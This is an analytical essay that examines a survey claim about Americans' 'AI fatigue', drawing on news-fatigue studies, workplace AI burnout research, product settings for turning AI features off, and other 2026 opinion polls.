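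War news in Ukraine is an even weaker comparison, because people living through a war have reasons to avoid the news that don't apply to news about AI. According to hmh.news' *Information fatigue is changing Ukrainians' news habits*, 46.2% of respondents in an online survey partly or completely limited how much war news they consumed in the second half of 2025. Their main reasons included emotional exhaustion, repetition and too much news.

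The 54% result is ordinary for this kind of question. A majority of Americans also say, in response to stricter questions, that they are worn out by the news and by presidential elections.

### Whether hearing more about AI makes people more tired of it

Americans have heard more about AI in recent years. Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked how much they say they have heard or read about it.

| Date | A lot | A little | Nothing at all |
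|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 59% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 33% | 56% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 53% | 6% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 5% |
| February 2026 | 48% | 48% | 3% |

Before 2026, Pew introduced the question by explaining that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew dropped the explanation in 2026, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable, and a one-point difference would mean little anyway. The rise from 26% to 47% came before the change and is much too large to be due to chance.

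The series is also limited because it measures how much people think they have heard in total, not how much they hear in a week. Someone who answered "a lot" in 2023 can't give a higher answer in 2026, even if the number of AI stories and advertisements around them has tripled. Counting stories and advertisements would measure the volume directly.

The published story claimed that AI fatigue is rising. This series and Talker Research's result support that claim only if more exposure causes more fatigue. Research on advertising and health campaigns gives this idea some support. People often like a message more after seeing it several times, because it becomes familiar and they learn from it. After many more repetitions, they have nothing left to learn and become bored and irritated. News differs from these messages because each story about a subject is supposed to contain something new.

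In *What Leads to Audience Issue Fatigue?*, Gurr and Metag (2023) tested the idea directly with the Swiss Brexit survey. Their coders analysed 1,275 reports about Brexit from 36 newspapers, news sites and television programmes. The researchers combined this analysis with 636 respondents' accounts of which outlets they used and how often, to estimate how much Brexit news each person had seen and what it was like.

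The amount of Brexit news had no significant effect on fatigue, and the estimate was slightly negative (−0.05, with a standard error of 0.03). People became slightly more tired if the reports they came across repeated old information, were complex, or treated politics as a contest of tactics. Each of these effects was 0.04, about twice its standard error, whereas a person's fatigue in the previous round had an effect of 0.78. Conflict, negativity and sensationalism made no clear difference. The three positive results are weak evidence on their own, because the researchers tested eight aspects of the coverage and a few could have come out positive partly by chance. The finding on repetition is the most believable because the German interviewees had made the same complaint.

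The result for exposure is also inconclusive. Gurr and Metag counted only news media, but people also heard about Brexit on social media and in conversation. Many may have been tired of it long before the study began, nearly three years after the referendum. Fatigue also makes people avoid a subject, so the most tired may have been seeing less of it, which would hide any effect of exposure on fatigue.

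This last problem also affects surveys that compare heavy and light users of news. In Pew Research Center's April 2024 survey, 40% of those who followed news about the presidential candidates very closely were worn out by the coverage, compared with 77% of those who didn't follow it closely at all. This may mean that interested people rarely tire of a subject, or that tired people stop following it. Younger people also follow the news less closely, and Eddy, Lipka and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans' Complicated Relationship With News* that 57% of adults under 50 were worn out by the amount of news, compared with 46% of older adults.

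Younger people are also more likely to get news without looking for it. Nearly three-quarters of adults under 30 mostly happen to come across it, and the same share of those aged 65 and over mostly seek it out. Perhaps unwanted news tires people more than a large amount of news does. That would fit the theory that people get annoyed when something gets in the way of what they are trying to do. People would then also be likely to tire of AI, because they often come across it in advertisements and in apps they opened for another purpose. But young and old differ in many other ways, and Pew's figures don't show whether this explanation is right.

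*Issue Fatigue Over the Course of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Wiedicke, Stehr and Rossmann, 2023) surveyed people in Germany in 2020 and 2021 and found that their fatigue with the subject increased over time. Yet people who looked for more information about Covid-19, or watched more public television news, were less fatigued. Fatigue evidently depends on more than how much news people follow. A person can also tire of a pandemic because it continues to disrupt life.

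The share of Americans worn out by election coverage stayed between 59% and 62% in all four of Pew's surveys. It was no higher in September 2024 than in April, although the election was much nearer. Among Democrats it fell from 66% to 59%, while among Republicans it barely moved (58% and 59%). Joe Biden withdrew from the race between the two surveys, so Democrats had a new candidate and there was something new to report. The fall among Democrats also fits the idea that repetition tires people more than volume does, though they may simply have been happier with the campaign.

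If the same is true of AI, the rise in Pew's "heard a lot" series is poor evidence that fatigue has risen. A new medical use of AI might revive people's interest, while another advertisement for an AI assistant would reduce it further. Coverage of AI as a race between companies might also tire people, if it affects them the way tactical coverage of Brexit did.

To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people several times, over a year or more, how tired they are of hearing about AI, using a scale and a question limited to hearing about it. They would also need to record how much each person hears about AI from news, advertisements, social media and conversation, and how much of it is new to them. They could then check whether people who hear more in one month are more tired in the next, allowing for how tired they were at the start. They could also check whether tired people start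 to avoid the subject.

An experiment would be more convincing. A news app could randomly assign willing users to three groups for two months: one would see half as many AI stories, one would see the usual number but without repetitive ones, and one would keep its usual feed. If the first group became less tired of hearing about AI than the third, the number of stories would matter. If only the second group did, editors could keep covering AI as much as they do now, provided they had something new to report.

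## Being worn out by using AI

Some people who said yes to Talker Research may have been tired from using AI, like the programmer who spends his afternoons checking AI-written code, rather than bored, like the retiree. The company's headline, "AI burnout looms over more than half of Americans", suggests that such work is wearing out most Americans. The story cites two accounts of working life to explain the result, one by the Forbes writer Caroline Castrillon and one by the software engineer Siddhant Khare. Research on AI and workload partly supports both accounts, but it mostly covers people who use AI in their jobs, and Talker Research didn't ask its respondents whether they had a job.

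### Castrillon's and Khare's accounts

Castrillon's June 2025 article is about "AI fatigue" among workers. In the sentence Talker Research quotes, she blames "organizational pressures, technological complexity and human psychology" for an environment that overwhelms workers. Presumably she means that employers push people to use AI, that the tools are hard to master and that people can adapt only so fast. The story gives no figures from her article. She wrote it more than eight months before the survey, so she was not explaining the 54%.

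*AI fatigue is real and nobody talks about it* (Khare, 2026) addresses engineers who use AI every day and feel more tired than they did before it existed. Khare builds infrastructure for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the technology news site Futurism, he wrote that he had produced more code in the past quarter than in any other of his career, and had also felt more drained. He used to spend a full day on one problem, but now he may work on six in a day because each "only takes an hour with AI", and switching between them exhausts him. He told Business Insider that he felt like a judge at a never-ending assembly line, approving one piece of code after another.

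Khare has not turned against AI, and he recommends using the time it saves for rest. His experience is believable, but he works in one of the occupations that use AI most.

### Burnout, overload and boredom

Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion, detachment from the job and reduced effectiveness that results from chronic stress at work. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate several statements. Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2025), in *From Gains to Strains*, gave software developers four, which covered exhaustion, loss of interest, whether their workload was manageable and how secure they felt about their future. Someone who is tired but not burned out might agree with "I feel mentally and physically exhausted from work" at the end of a bad week and still enjoy the job and do it well.

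Short-term mental overload happens when work demands more attention than a person has left that day. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) quotes a finance director who went back and forth with AI until it was impossible to tell whether the result made sense, and who had to stop and return to it the next day. Rest helps with this overload, but a person with burnout may come back from a holiday to the same job and feel no better. Repeated overload could plausibly lead to burnout, but a person can have one without the other.

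Boredom with a subject needs no effort at all. The retiree who is bored of AI stories can change the channel.

Talker Research asked about being tired "of" hearing about AI or using it, which fits boredom better than exhaustion. "Tired of using AI" normally means fed up with it, while "tired from using AI" would mean that using it had drained the person. Even a respondent thinking of their own use might have meant only that a chatbot kept giving them bad answers.

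Writers use the phrase "AI fatigue" for different things, so research on one is weak evidence about the others. *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts*, a 2026 study of university students, uses it for strain that builds up through repeated use of AI, most often as cognitive overload or loss of motivation. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, uses it for exhaustion at the pace of AI's progress. Talker Research wrote "the fatigue is setting in" about people who were tired of hearing about AI.

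### How AI could make work more tiring

The most common explanation is that workers check AI output instead of doing the work themselves. An AI tool produces a draft in seconds, and the worker reads it, decides whether it is right, asks for changes and reads it again. According to *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a paper on software engineering, the effort is in judging several plausible options rather than writing code from scratch. The worker also loses the easier parts of the day. Khare says "doing" used to give him a break between hard decisions, and Rock and Weller (2026), in *AI is frying our brains*, make the same argument about writing emails.

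InternetUA's *Замість полегшення — вигорання* ("Burnout instead of relief", 2026) covers a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Glean, which sells AI tools to businesses, produced the survey report with university researchers. Respondents spent an average of 6.4 hours a week giving AI tools context, checking their answers and correcting mistakes, which the researchers call "botsitting". But 75% thought AI made them more productive, so the time may still have been worthwhile for many of them.

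Running several tools at once adds a separate strain. A worker gives one tool a task, turns to another while waiting, and then has to remember what the first was for. Francesco Bonacci, the founder of Cua AI, ended up with many half-finished projects this way, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Time that AI frees can also fill with new work. Researchers led by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, followed a technology company with 200 employees for eight months. They found that AI sped up some tasks, so people expected faster work. To keep up, employees relied on AI more, which led them to attempt a wider range of tasks and gave them more to do. The company hadn't forced anyone to use AI, and employees took on the extra work themselves, often without noticing how much it had grown. The researchers linked this cycle to more burnout, though a study of one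 technology company can't show how common it is elsewhere.

Finally, the tools keep changing, so engineers have to start learning again whenever a better one comes out. Khare felt bogged down by new models and methods that he had to study before he could get on with his work. Hearing about AI and using it are hard to separate in his case, because an announcement that the retiree can ignore may change how Khare has to work. This is the best defence of Talker Research's decision to ask about both in one question, but it applies mainly to people in jobs like his.

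### The "brain fry" study

The figures closest to Khare's experience come from *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Harvard Business Review published it on 5 March, the day Talker Research's fieldwork began. The researchers surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies and asked those who used AI whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Axios reported that 14% said yes.

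This question has some of the same faults as Talker Research's. It asks whether respondents have ever had the experience, it combines using AI with overseeing it, and its wording encourages a yes. But it is much stricter, because respondents had to have felt mental fatigue and to believe that too much AI caused it. Some workers who were tired by AI may have said no because they didn't think they used it too much. Others may have blamed AI for fatigue caused by a job that was already too demanding.

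Workers whose AI tasks needed close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. Among workers with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of other workers. Brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support.

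These comparisons are between different people in one survey, so they don't prove that AI caused the differences. Companies may give the most AI tools to staff who already have the most demanding jobs, and managers who offer good training may be better managers in other ways. Rogelberg's Fortune article nevertheless carried a headline about AI making workers "more exhausted, not more productive", which doesn't fit the higher productivity among people with three tools or fewer.

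*Do You Have ‘Brain Fry’?* (Shibu, 2026) also reports that workers in the study who used AI only to automate routine tasks had lower burnout scores, and attributes this to their having more energy for meaningful work. This seems to contradict Khare, who missed the easier parts of his job, but both could be right. Writing simple code may be more restful than filling in the same form repeatedly. Losing a natural break could also make an afternoon more tiring, even if getting rid of drudgery made the job more bearable over a year. The researchers treat brain fry and burnout as different conditions, so AI use could raise one and lower the other.

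### Other evidence of strain and relief

Feng and colleagues studied burnout directly, using survey answers from 442 software developers. They compared burnout with job demands (workload and pressure to use AI), job resources (control over one's work and help with learning AI) and how favourably developers viewed AI. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Developers whose job demands were one standard deviation higher tended to score 0.40 higher on burnout, with the other factors held equal. Those with one standard deviation more resources tended to score 0.36 lower, and those whose view of AI was one standard deviation more favourable tended to score 0.25 lower.

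Feng and colleagues' data are too limited to show that adopting AI increases burnout by raising job demands, as they conclude. They surveyed developers only once, and their model did not include how often each developer used AI. The paper's two example workload statements, one of which is "My job requires me to work harder", do not mention AI either. Since one of the four burnout statements was about whether the workload was manageable, some link between workload and burnout was almost guaranteed.

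The developers' comments are more informative about Castrillon's "organizational pressures". One wrote that the tools were fine but their effect on leaders' expectations was "absolutely awful". Another said developers had to use AI, even if they didn't need it, so that management could have a figure. Other developers could choose when to use it and had few complaints. In the statistical model, though, workload contributed more to job demands than pressure to use AI did. The separate contribution of that pressure fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.064).

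Other surveys are more favourable to AI. *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out* (Davison, 2026) describes a survey of 8,200 people in ten countries whose jobs require them to be physically present. Those who used AI at work were less likely to report burnout. UKG, which ran the survey, has an interest in this result because it sells AI software for managing staff. Another possible explanation is that employers that provide new tools may also treat their workers better in general. But the survey covers a large part of the workforce that studies of programmers leave out, including workers such as nurses and shop assistants, who are unlikely to spend all day reviewing AI-written code.

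Even programmers often describe AI as helpful. Before starting the study's tasks, participants in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) rated statements from 1 to 5. They mostly agreed that AI made their work less strenuous (average 4.05) and tended to agree that it reduced mental effort (3.59). They were less sure that it made them feel more fulfilled (2.91), and ten disagreed.

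Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, for the polling company Gallup, that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but that most see no change in mental effort. If so, Khare's experience is real but not typical, even among frequent users.

### Whether the survey supports the headline

Talker Research's respondents used AI much less than Khare does. Only 16% used it daily. Even if all of them were among the 54% who said yes to question 5, at least 38 of those 54 percentage points came from people who did not use it every day. Adding those who used it a few times a week brings the total to 37%, which still leaves at least 17 points from people who used AI a few times a month at most, never used it, or didn't know whether they did. The last two groups made up about 31% of the sample, and using AI is unlikely to have exhausted them.

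AI can still wear out people who rarely use it. A manager may have to correct reports that colleagues wrote with a chatbot, and an illustrator may lose sleep worrying about whether she will have work next year. Both could reasonably say yes to question 5, but so could the retiree, and their answers would look the same.

Talker Research asked about stress and exhaustion later in the questionnaire, but didn't connect either to AI. Respondents reported how many days a month they felt stressed, and could choose "stressful" or "exhausting" to describe 2026 so far. The company could check whether people who were tired of AI were also more stressed, but money and health cause stress too, and without a question about employment it couldn't separate stress at work from stress elsewhere.

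A charitable reader might take "looms over" as a warning that burnout could follow, or take "burnout" in its everyday sense of being fed up. The survey doesn't support the warning, because it has no evidence that people who get tired of AI later burn out. The everyday sense is closer to the survey's question, but Castrillon's and Khare's accounts make readers think of exhaustion at work.

The brain fry study gives a rough idea of how far off the headline might be. If 14% of the AI users in Talker Research's survey had experienced brain fry, they would make up about 10% of all respondents (0.14 × 0.69 ≈ 0.10). The true share could be lower, since many of these users rarely used AI and some were probably retired, or higher if the study's strict question missed people. Some of the 2,000 respondents may well have been exhausted by AI at work, but the 54% figure doesn't measure how many, and the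 available research suggests far fewer than half.

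## Whether AI is impossible to escape

Talker Research wrote that 46% of respondents found AI "nearly impossible to escape", but that figure comes from question 1, which was about how often they hear about AI. Only question 6 was about whether people could keep AI out of their lives, and 41% thought they could.

### The four answers to question 1

Respondents picked the statement that "best describes how often you hear about artificial intelligence (AI)". They had four to choose from:

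- "It's everywhere — it feels like I can never escape it." (46%)
- "I mostly see it on social media or at work." (29%)
- "I don't personally hear about it that often."
- "I actively avoid hearing about AI." (about 25% together with the previous answer)

These answers don't form a scale. They describe a feeling, a place, a frequency and a habit, so two can fit the same person. For example, someone may avoid hearing about AI because it feels inescapable. A person who enjoys hearing about AI on television every evening has no suitable answer, because the closest one, "It's everywhere", includes a complaint.

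Some of the 46% probably chose it for that reason. Only 30% of respondents felt negative about AI, so at least 16 of the 46 percentage points came from people who felt positive or neutral. "It feels like I can never escape it" is also a weaker statement than the one in the story, because people can feel that way without believing that AI is impossible to escape.

Talker Research and the Idaho Business Review both described AI as being "pushed" on the 29%, but the 29% made no complaint. Lee went further for WDBO and left out social media and work, writing only that 29% feel AI is "being pushed onto them". An architect who follows AI accounts on social media for fun could choose the same answer as a clerk whose manager makes her use a chatbot, though only the clerk has had AI pushed on her.

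The rewording matters because the story introduces these people as "a further 29%" right after the 46%. A reader who adds the two will conclude that three-quarters of Americans feel they can't escape AI.

The story omits the remaining 25%, about 500 of the 2,000 respondents, who either don't hear about AI often or actively avoid hearing about it. Those who don't hear about it often are direct evidence that AI isn't everywhere, at least for them. Those who avoid hearing about it may be the most tired of it, and they have already tried to escape. Talker Research hasn't published how many respondents gave each answer, so either group could be tiny.

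### Four things a person might want to escape

"Escaping AI" can mean at least four things. A person may want to hear about it less often in the news, in advertisements and from colleagues. They may want to stop encountering it in products such as search engines and word processors. They may object when a company or employer adds AI to something they need and gives them no practical way to refuse. Or they may not want others to use AI to make decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan or a job. Question 1 covers only hearing about AI.

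A man who moves to a cabin and unplugs everything still hasn't escaped AI completely, because his bank or insurer may use it to assess him. But he no longer hears about AI or encounters it in products, and companies can't impose new features on a phone he doesn't have.

A woman who avoids chatbots but reads the AI summaries above her search results every day might truthfully tell a pollster that she never uses AI, if she thinks of AI as chatbots. One person in Axios' *The AI perception bubble* (2026) makes a similar point about people who call themselves anti-AI without recognising how much of daily life already involves it. The summaries are imposed on her only if she minds them. If she finds them useful, she has nothing to escape from.

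In the third case, AI software screens a man's job application before any person reads it. He may rarely hear about AI and own no product that contains it, and he could truthfully choose "I don't personally hear about it that often". Yet AI may affect his life more than the woman's. He can escape it only by not applying, and he may not know that the employer uses it.

Of these three people, the one least likely to complain in question 1 has the least power to get away from AI.

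### Questions 6 and 7

Question 6 is closer to the claim in Talker Research's story. It begins "If you were to ever feel tired of AI", and respondents rated how effectively they could "escape" it, "meaning find a way to not allow it into your life". The five answers range from "very effectively" to "very ineffectively", with a neutral one in the middle. The published 41% presumably combines the two "effectively" answers.

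The survey asked everyone this hypothetical question, including the 54% who had just said they were tired of hearing about AI or using it. The answers are predictions that many respondents have probably never tested, for example by trying to remove an AI assistant from a work laptop, so they can't know how hard it would be.

The question also doesn't specify what people would have to give up to escape AI. Someone who plans to stop opening ChatGPT and someone who plans to give up the internet could both answer "very effectively". Nearly anyone can avoid AI products by sacrificing enough money, convenience or work. When people call something impossible to escape, they usually mean that escaping it would take unreasonable sacrifices, and the 41% doesn't show how many had reasonable ones in mind.

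Talker Research didn't publish the share of respondents who answered "very ineffectively", which is the number that would best support "nearly impossible to escape". That share is at most about 59%, which is everyone outside the 41%, and it is lower if anyone chose the neutral answer or "somewhat ineffectively".

The 46% who feel that they can never escape AI and the 41% who think that they could may be entirely different people, since the two figures add up to only 87%. All of the 41% could also be among the 46%, but even that would not be a contradiction. A commuter who passes AI advertisements at every station may feel that she can never escape hearing about AI and still be confident that she could live without any AI product.

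Question 7 then asked people how they would escape, with a box for their own words and the alternative "Prefer not to say". The story's three quotations come from here. One respondent would "Buy or rent a cabin on a lake in Minnesota", another would "Destroy my phone", and a third thought that the only way was to cut yourself off completely, though you "could probably just watch TV". (Television is where the retiree keeps hearing about AI.)

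According to the story, some Americans "are contemplating" how they could escape the technology. The survey can't show that, because Talker Research raised the idea itself and then asked for a plan. Someone who had never thought about escaping AI may have typed a joke about a phone. The story also puts the three replies directly after the 41%, as if they were that group's strategies, although everyone was asked. The respondent who said they would have to be cut off completely sounds more like someone who thought escape would barely work.

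Editors choose quotations like these because they are vivid, so they don't reliably show what other people wrote. Talker Research could have counted how many replies fell into each of a few types, such as ignoring the news, no longer using chatbots, changing settings and going offline. If most people had written "I just wouldn't use it", AI would have looked quite easy to escape.

### How often Americans come across AI

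A Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 adults, which finished ten days before Talker Research began its own, is a better source on contact with AI. Pew asked respondents for "just your impression" of how often they interact with AI, and 51% said at least once a day (7% almost constantly, 29% several times a day and 15% about once a day).

Pew found that 51% of adults interact with AI daily, far more than the 16% who told Talker Research that they use it every day. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since people "use" a tool on purpose but can "interact" with one they didn't ask for. Consistent with this, Pew found that only 24% of adults used a chatbot at least once a day, so at least 27 of the 51 percentage points came from people who had their daily contact with AI in some other way.

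Search is an obvious candidate. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results at least occasionally, 30% said they didn't, and 10% were not sure. Since only 49% used chatbots, at least 11% of adults, like the woman in the example, read AI summaries without using a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that adults under 30 were the most likely to read them, at 72%, and people aged 65 and over were the least likely.

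The share of Americans who think they interact with AI at least daily fell from 41% in December 2022 to 34% in February 2024, and has grown since. It is very unlikely that fewer Americans encountered AI in early 2024 than just after ChatGPT's release. Perhaps people had started to think of AI as chatbots and stopped counting recommendations or voice assistants. The series measures what people notice and call AI, which may not include the spam filter in their email.

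Chatbots are easy to avoid. Half of adults (51%) didn't use one, and two-thirds of them thought they were not too likely or not at all likely to start within a year. Household devices that use AI are also mostly optional. Pew found that 18% of adults had a doorbell that uses AI, 13% a vacuum cleaner and 11% a thermostat. Doorbells are a partial exception, because some can recognise a person at the door, and visitors can't switch them off.

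None of this directly measures whether people can escape AI. Someone who interacts with AI all day may be an enthusiast who isn't trying to get away from it. To test the claim, a pollster would have to ask people who have tried to avoid AI whether they could.

### Which products have an off switch

The settings in common products are a more concrete test of whether people can avoid AI, and they vary widely. Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools Like Gemini, Apple Intelligence, Copilot*, an undated guide from the American product-testing organisation, covers several large companies. The table draws on that guide, newer ones and the companies' own pages.

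| Product | Can a user turn the AI off? | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | No | A filter hides the summaries, along with other features |
| DuckDuckGo (search engine) | Yes | None given |
| Firefox (browser) | Yes, with one switch | Covers Firefox's own features, not the websites it opens |
| iPhone, iPad and Mac | Yes, with one switch | Separate on each device |
| Samsung phones | Yes | One tool at a time |
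| Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Yes, with a personal account | Separate in each program and on each device |
| Google Docs and Slides | No | Gmail's writing tools can go, but these stay |
| Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | No | Facebook users can stop AI summaries of comments on their own posts |

Google Search is the most important case because many people encounter AI there without looking for it. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes AI Overviews, the company's AI summaries, as a core feature and states that such features "cannot be turned off". People can instead select a "Web" filter that shows only text links, but they must do so after each search.

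*You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) explains how to make that filter the default in Google's Chrome browser. It takes six steps, including pasting in a line of code. Corbett did it and lost the top news stories, the Wikipedia summaries and the use of the search bar as a calculator. Another method is to type "-ai" after every search, which removes the summary but spoils searches about AI. A determined person can therefore avoid Google's summaries by permanently giving up a little convenience, but many people who want to avoid them may never learn how.

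Users can also escape AI in search easily, since changing search engine is free and takes a minute. Singh (2026), in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, reports that Google itself suggested DuckDuckGo to a user who wanted search without AI.

Two changes that Google made in November 2026 don't turn off its AI summaries, though they might seem to at a quick glance. Google's *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026) announces a setting that lets people keep their search history but refuse its use in training AI. *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that a button on Google's home page now switches between ordinary search, which includes the summaries, and AI Mode, a conversational version.

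The clearest case of AI being imposed on people is in schools. *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Google has told schools they will lose its search engine altogether if they don't want AI Overviews to appear for students. Google says it is giving schools "more choice, not less", and that its AI will guide pupils through problems step by step instead of giving quick answers. *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) rejects this and argues that Google could trivially easily provide a search page without AI. *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (ABC News, 2026) lends this some support, reporting that Los Angeles school officials have disabled the summaries on school-issued devices. If a school district can do this on the devices it manages, the lack of a switch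 for everyone else looks like a business decision.

Other companies let people turn AI off. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* describes a single switch, "Block AI enhancements", that arrived in the Firefox browser on 24 February 2026, nine days before Talker Research's fieldwork. It blocks current generative AI features, such as chatbots in the sidebar, and any that Mozilla adds later. Firefox also keeps the setting through updates, whereas with most products a person who has turned everything off has to check again after the next update. Notebookcheck (2026) contrasts Firefox with Chrome and Edge, which come with Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

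On Apple's devices, one switch turns off Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026) says this also deletes the AI models from the device. The university calls the features opt-in, but Consumer Reports found that recent updates had turned them on by default. If the features are on by default, people who object to having AI imposed on them have to find the switch and turn them off.

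AI is harder to escape in office software, mainly because people use it for work. Morgan, in *How to remove AI from your life*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, explains how to untick Copilot in Word. People with a personal account have to repeat this in Excel and PowerPoint, and on any other computer they use. People who sign in with a work or school account may not see the option at all, since their organisation controls it. A Which? adviser reports that members ask how to remove Copilot from office programs far more often than any other AI feature. These members pay for technical help, so their requests don't show how common the wish is, but they have tried to remove AI and got stuck.

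An American with a personal laptop and an iPhone could remove most of the AI from them in an hour, so "nearly impossible" is too strong in that case. The phrase is about right for someone who needs Google Docs for work or WhatsApp for family, unless they can persuade their colleagues or family to switch too.

### Wanting more control

Many people seem to want more say than these settings give them. The Verge Today's *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives* reports a 2025 Pew survey in which 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and 57% felt they had little or none. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% of people must be in both groups, whereas Talker Research's 46% and 41% don't have to overlap.

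This is better evidence of frustration than question 1, because it separates what people want from what they think they have. But wanting control over AI is different from wanting to be rid of it. The programmer worn out from checking AI-written code might want to choose his own tools, and the woman who reads search summaries might want them only for some searches. The headline on The Verge Today's page, about Americans wanting AI "out of" their personal lives, overstates the 61% result.

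The job applicant can't get the control he needs from a settings menu. He would have to be told that software had screened him and be able to ask for a person to look again, which is up to employers and lawmakers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Some of them may have been thinking of hiring software, and others of powerful models that nobody can stop.

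## Tiredness compared with dislike, worry and disappointment

Besides asking whether people were tired of hearing about AI, Talker Research asked how they felt about it and whether it had met their expectations. The published answers show that some of the 54% who said they were tired neither disliked AI nor found it disappointing, so the figure is not the share of Americans who have turned against AI. The company didn't ask about worry, which other pollsters measured throughout 2026.

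### How far tiredness and dislike overlap

Question 2 in Talker Research's questionnaire was "how positively or negatively do you feel about the technology?", and 30% chose one of the two negative answers. Even if all of them were among the 54% who said yes to question 5, the other 24 percentage points would have to come from people who felt positive or neutral. At least 24% of the sample, or about 480 people, were therefore tired of AI without disliking it.

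The 24% is a minimum. If some of the people who disliked AI weren't tired of it, more of the tired people must have felt positive or neutral. The published figures fit both of these extremes and everything in between:

| Group | If the overlap is as large as possible | If it is as small as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tired and negative | 30% | 0% |
| Tired, but positive or neutral | 24% | 54% |
| Negative, but not tired (or unsure) | 0% | 30% |
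| Neither tired nor negative | 46% | 16% |

The same reasoning works for any two percentages of one group. The overlap is at most the smaller percentage and at least their sum minus 100, or zero if that is negative. With 54% tired of hearing about AI and 69% using it, at least 54 + 69 − 100 = 23% were both tired of hearing about AI and using it. These limits describe only the 2,000 people who took the survey, so they don't depend on random sampling. Rounding could shift each limit by about a point.

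To find how many people were both tired of AI and negative about it, Talker Research would need a cross-tabulation, a table that counts people by their answers to two questions at once. None of its planned breakdowns covers feelings about AI. If tiredness and dislike were unrelated, about 16% of the sample would be in both groups (0.54 × 0.30). The true figure is probably higher, since people who dislike something have more reason to get sick of it. If it were 25%, for instance, 83% of those who disliked AI would be tired of it, compared with 41% of everyone else.

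Other pollsters publish such tables. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down its results by party, age and how much people use AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a survey of 1,397 adults in March, shows why such breakdowns are useful. Overall, 38% were very concerned about AI. The figure was 50% among people who felt they knew a great deal about AI and 31% among those who knew hardly anything, the opposite of what we would expect if concern came from unfamiliarity.

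Even a cross-tabulation would leave some doubt about the neutral 30%. A teacher who loves AI for planning lessons but hates it in her pupils' essays might well choose "neither positively nor negatively", even though she has many complaints about it.

### Disappointment and question 4

Disappointment means something fell short of a person's expectations. In Question 4, Talker Research asked respondents whether AI had lived up to theirs. They could answer "Yes, completely", "Yes, somewhat", "No, but maybe someday" or a firmer no.

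Talker Research's story paraphrased "Yes, somewhat", the answer 48% of users gave, as "only partially", which makes a qualified yes sound like a complaint. The story also added the phrase "capabilities they were told", although the question doesn't mention anyone telling respondents what AI could do. This suggests that AI companies promised too much. Some respondents may think so, but others may have got their expectations from films or relatives.

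Only people who used AI answered question 4, which asked whether it had met their expectations. The two "no" answers add up to 23% of users, or about 16% of the sample. The two "yes" answers, which include people who said AI had only partly met their expectations, add up to 78% of users, or about 54% of the sample. The same share of the sample said they ever felt tired of AI.

By these figures, dislike and disappointment cannot explain all of the tiredness. Even if everyone who disliked AI and every disappointed user was tired of it, and the two groups did not overlap, they would make up only 46% of the sample, while 54% were tired of AI. At least 8% of the sample must have been tired of it for some other reason.

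Question 4, which asks about expectations, probably misses many of the most disappointed people. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024, found it useless and gave up would answer "never" to question 3 and skip question 4. Someone who expected AI to write badly, and found that it did, could truthfully say that it had lived up to their expectations completely, despite having a low opinion of it.

A tool can also work as people expected without being enjoyable. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the February survey that also measured contact with AI, 61% of chatbot users said that chatbots helped their productivity, but only 36% enjoyed using them a great deal or a fair amount. A quarter enjoyed them little or not at all. Someone in that quarter could be tired of using AI without being disappointed by it.

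### How pollsters measured worry

Worry is about harm that may still come, so people can worry about AI while using and liking it. Several polls in 2026 measured worry in quite different ways. They include the Quinnipiac and Pew surveys, Gallup's survey with Bentley University (2026), and Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026). KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026) and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) report results from NBC News and from the Associated Press and NORC (AP-NORC).

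| Poll | Respondents | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 5,119 adults | AI is advancing too quickly; too slowly; at about the right pace; not sure | 63% too quickly |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 adults | AI will do more good than harm in daily life; more harm than good | 55% more harm |
| Gallup, 2026 | US adults | AI does more harm than good; more good than harm; equal amounts | 39% more harm |
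| Verasight, July | 1,690 adults | Agree or disagree with feeling anxious about the rise of AI | 61% agree |
| NBC News, September | Over 7,000 adults | More worried than excited; more excited than worried | 70% more worried |
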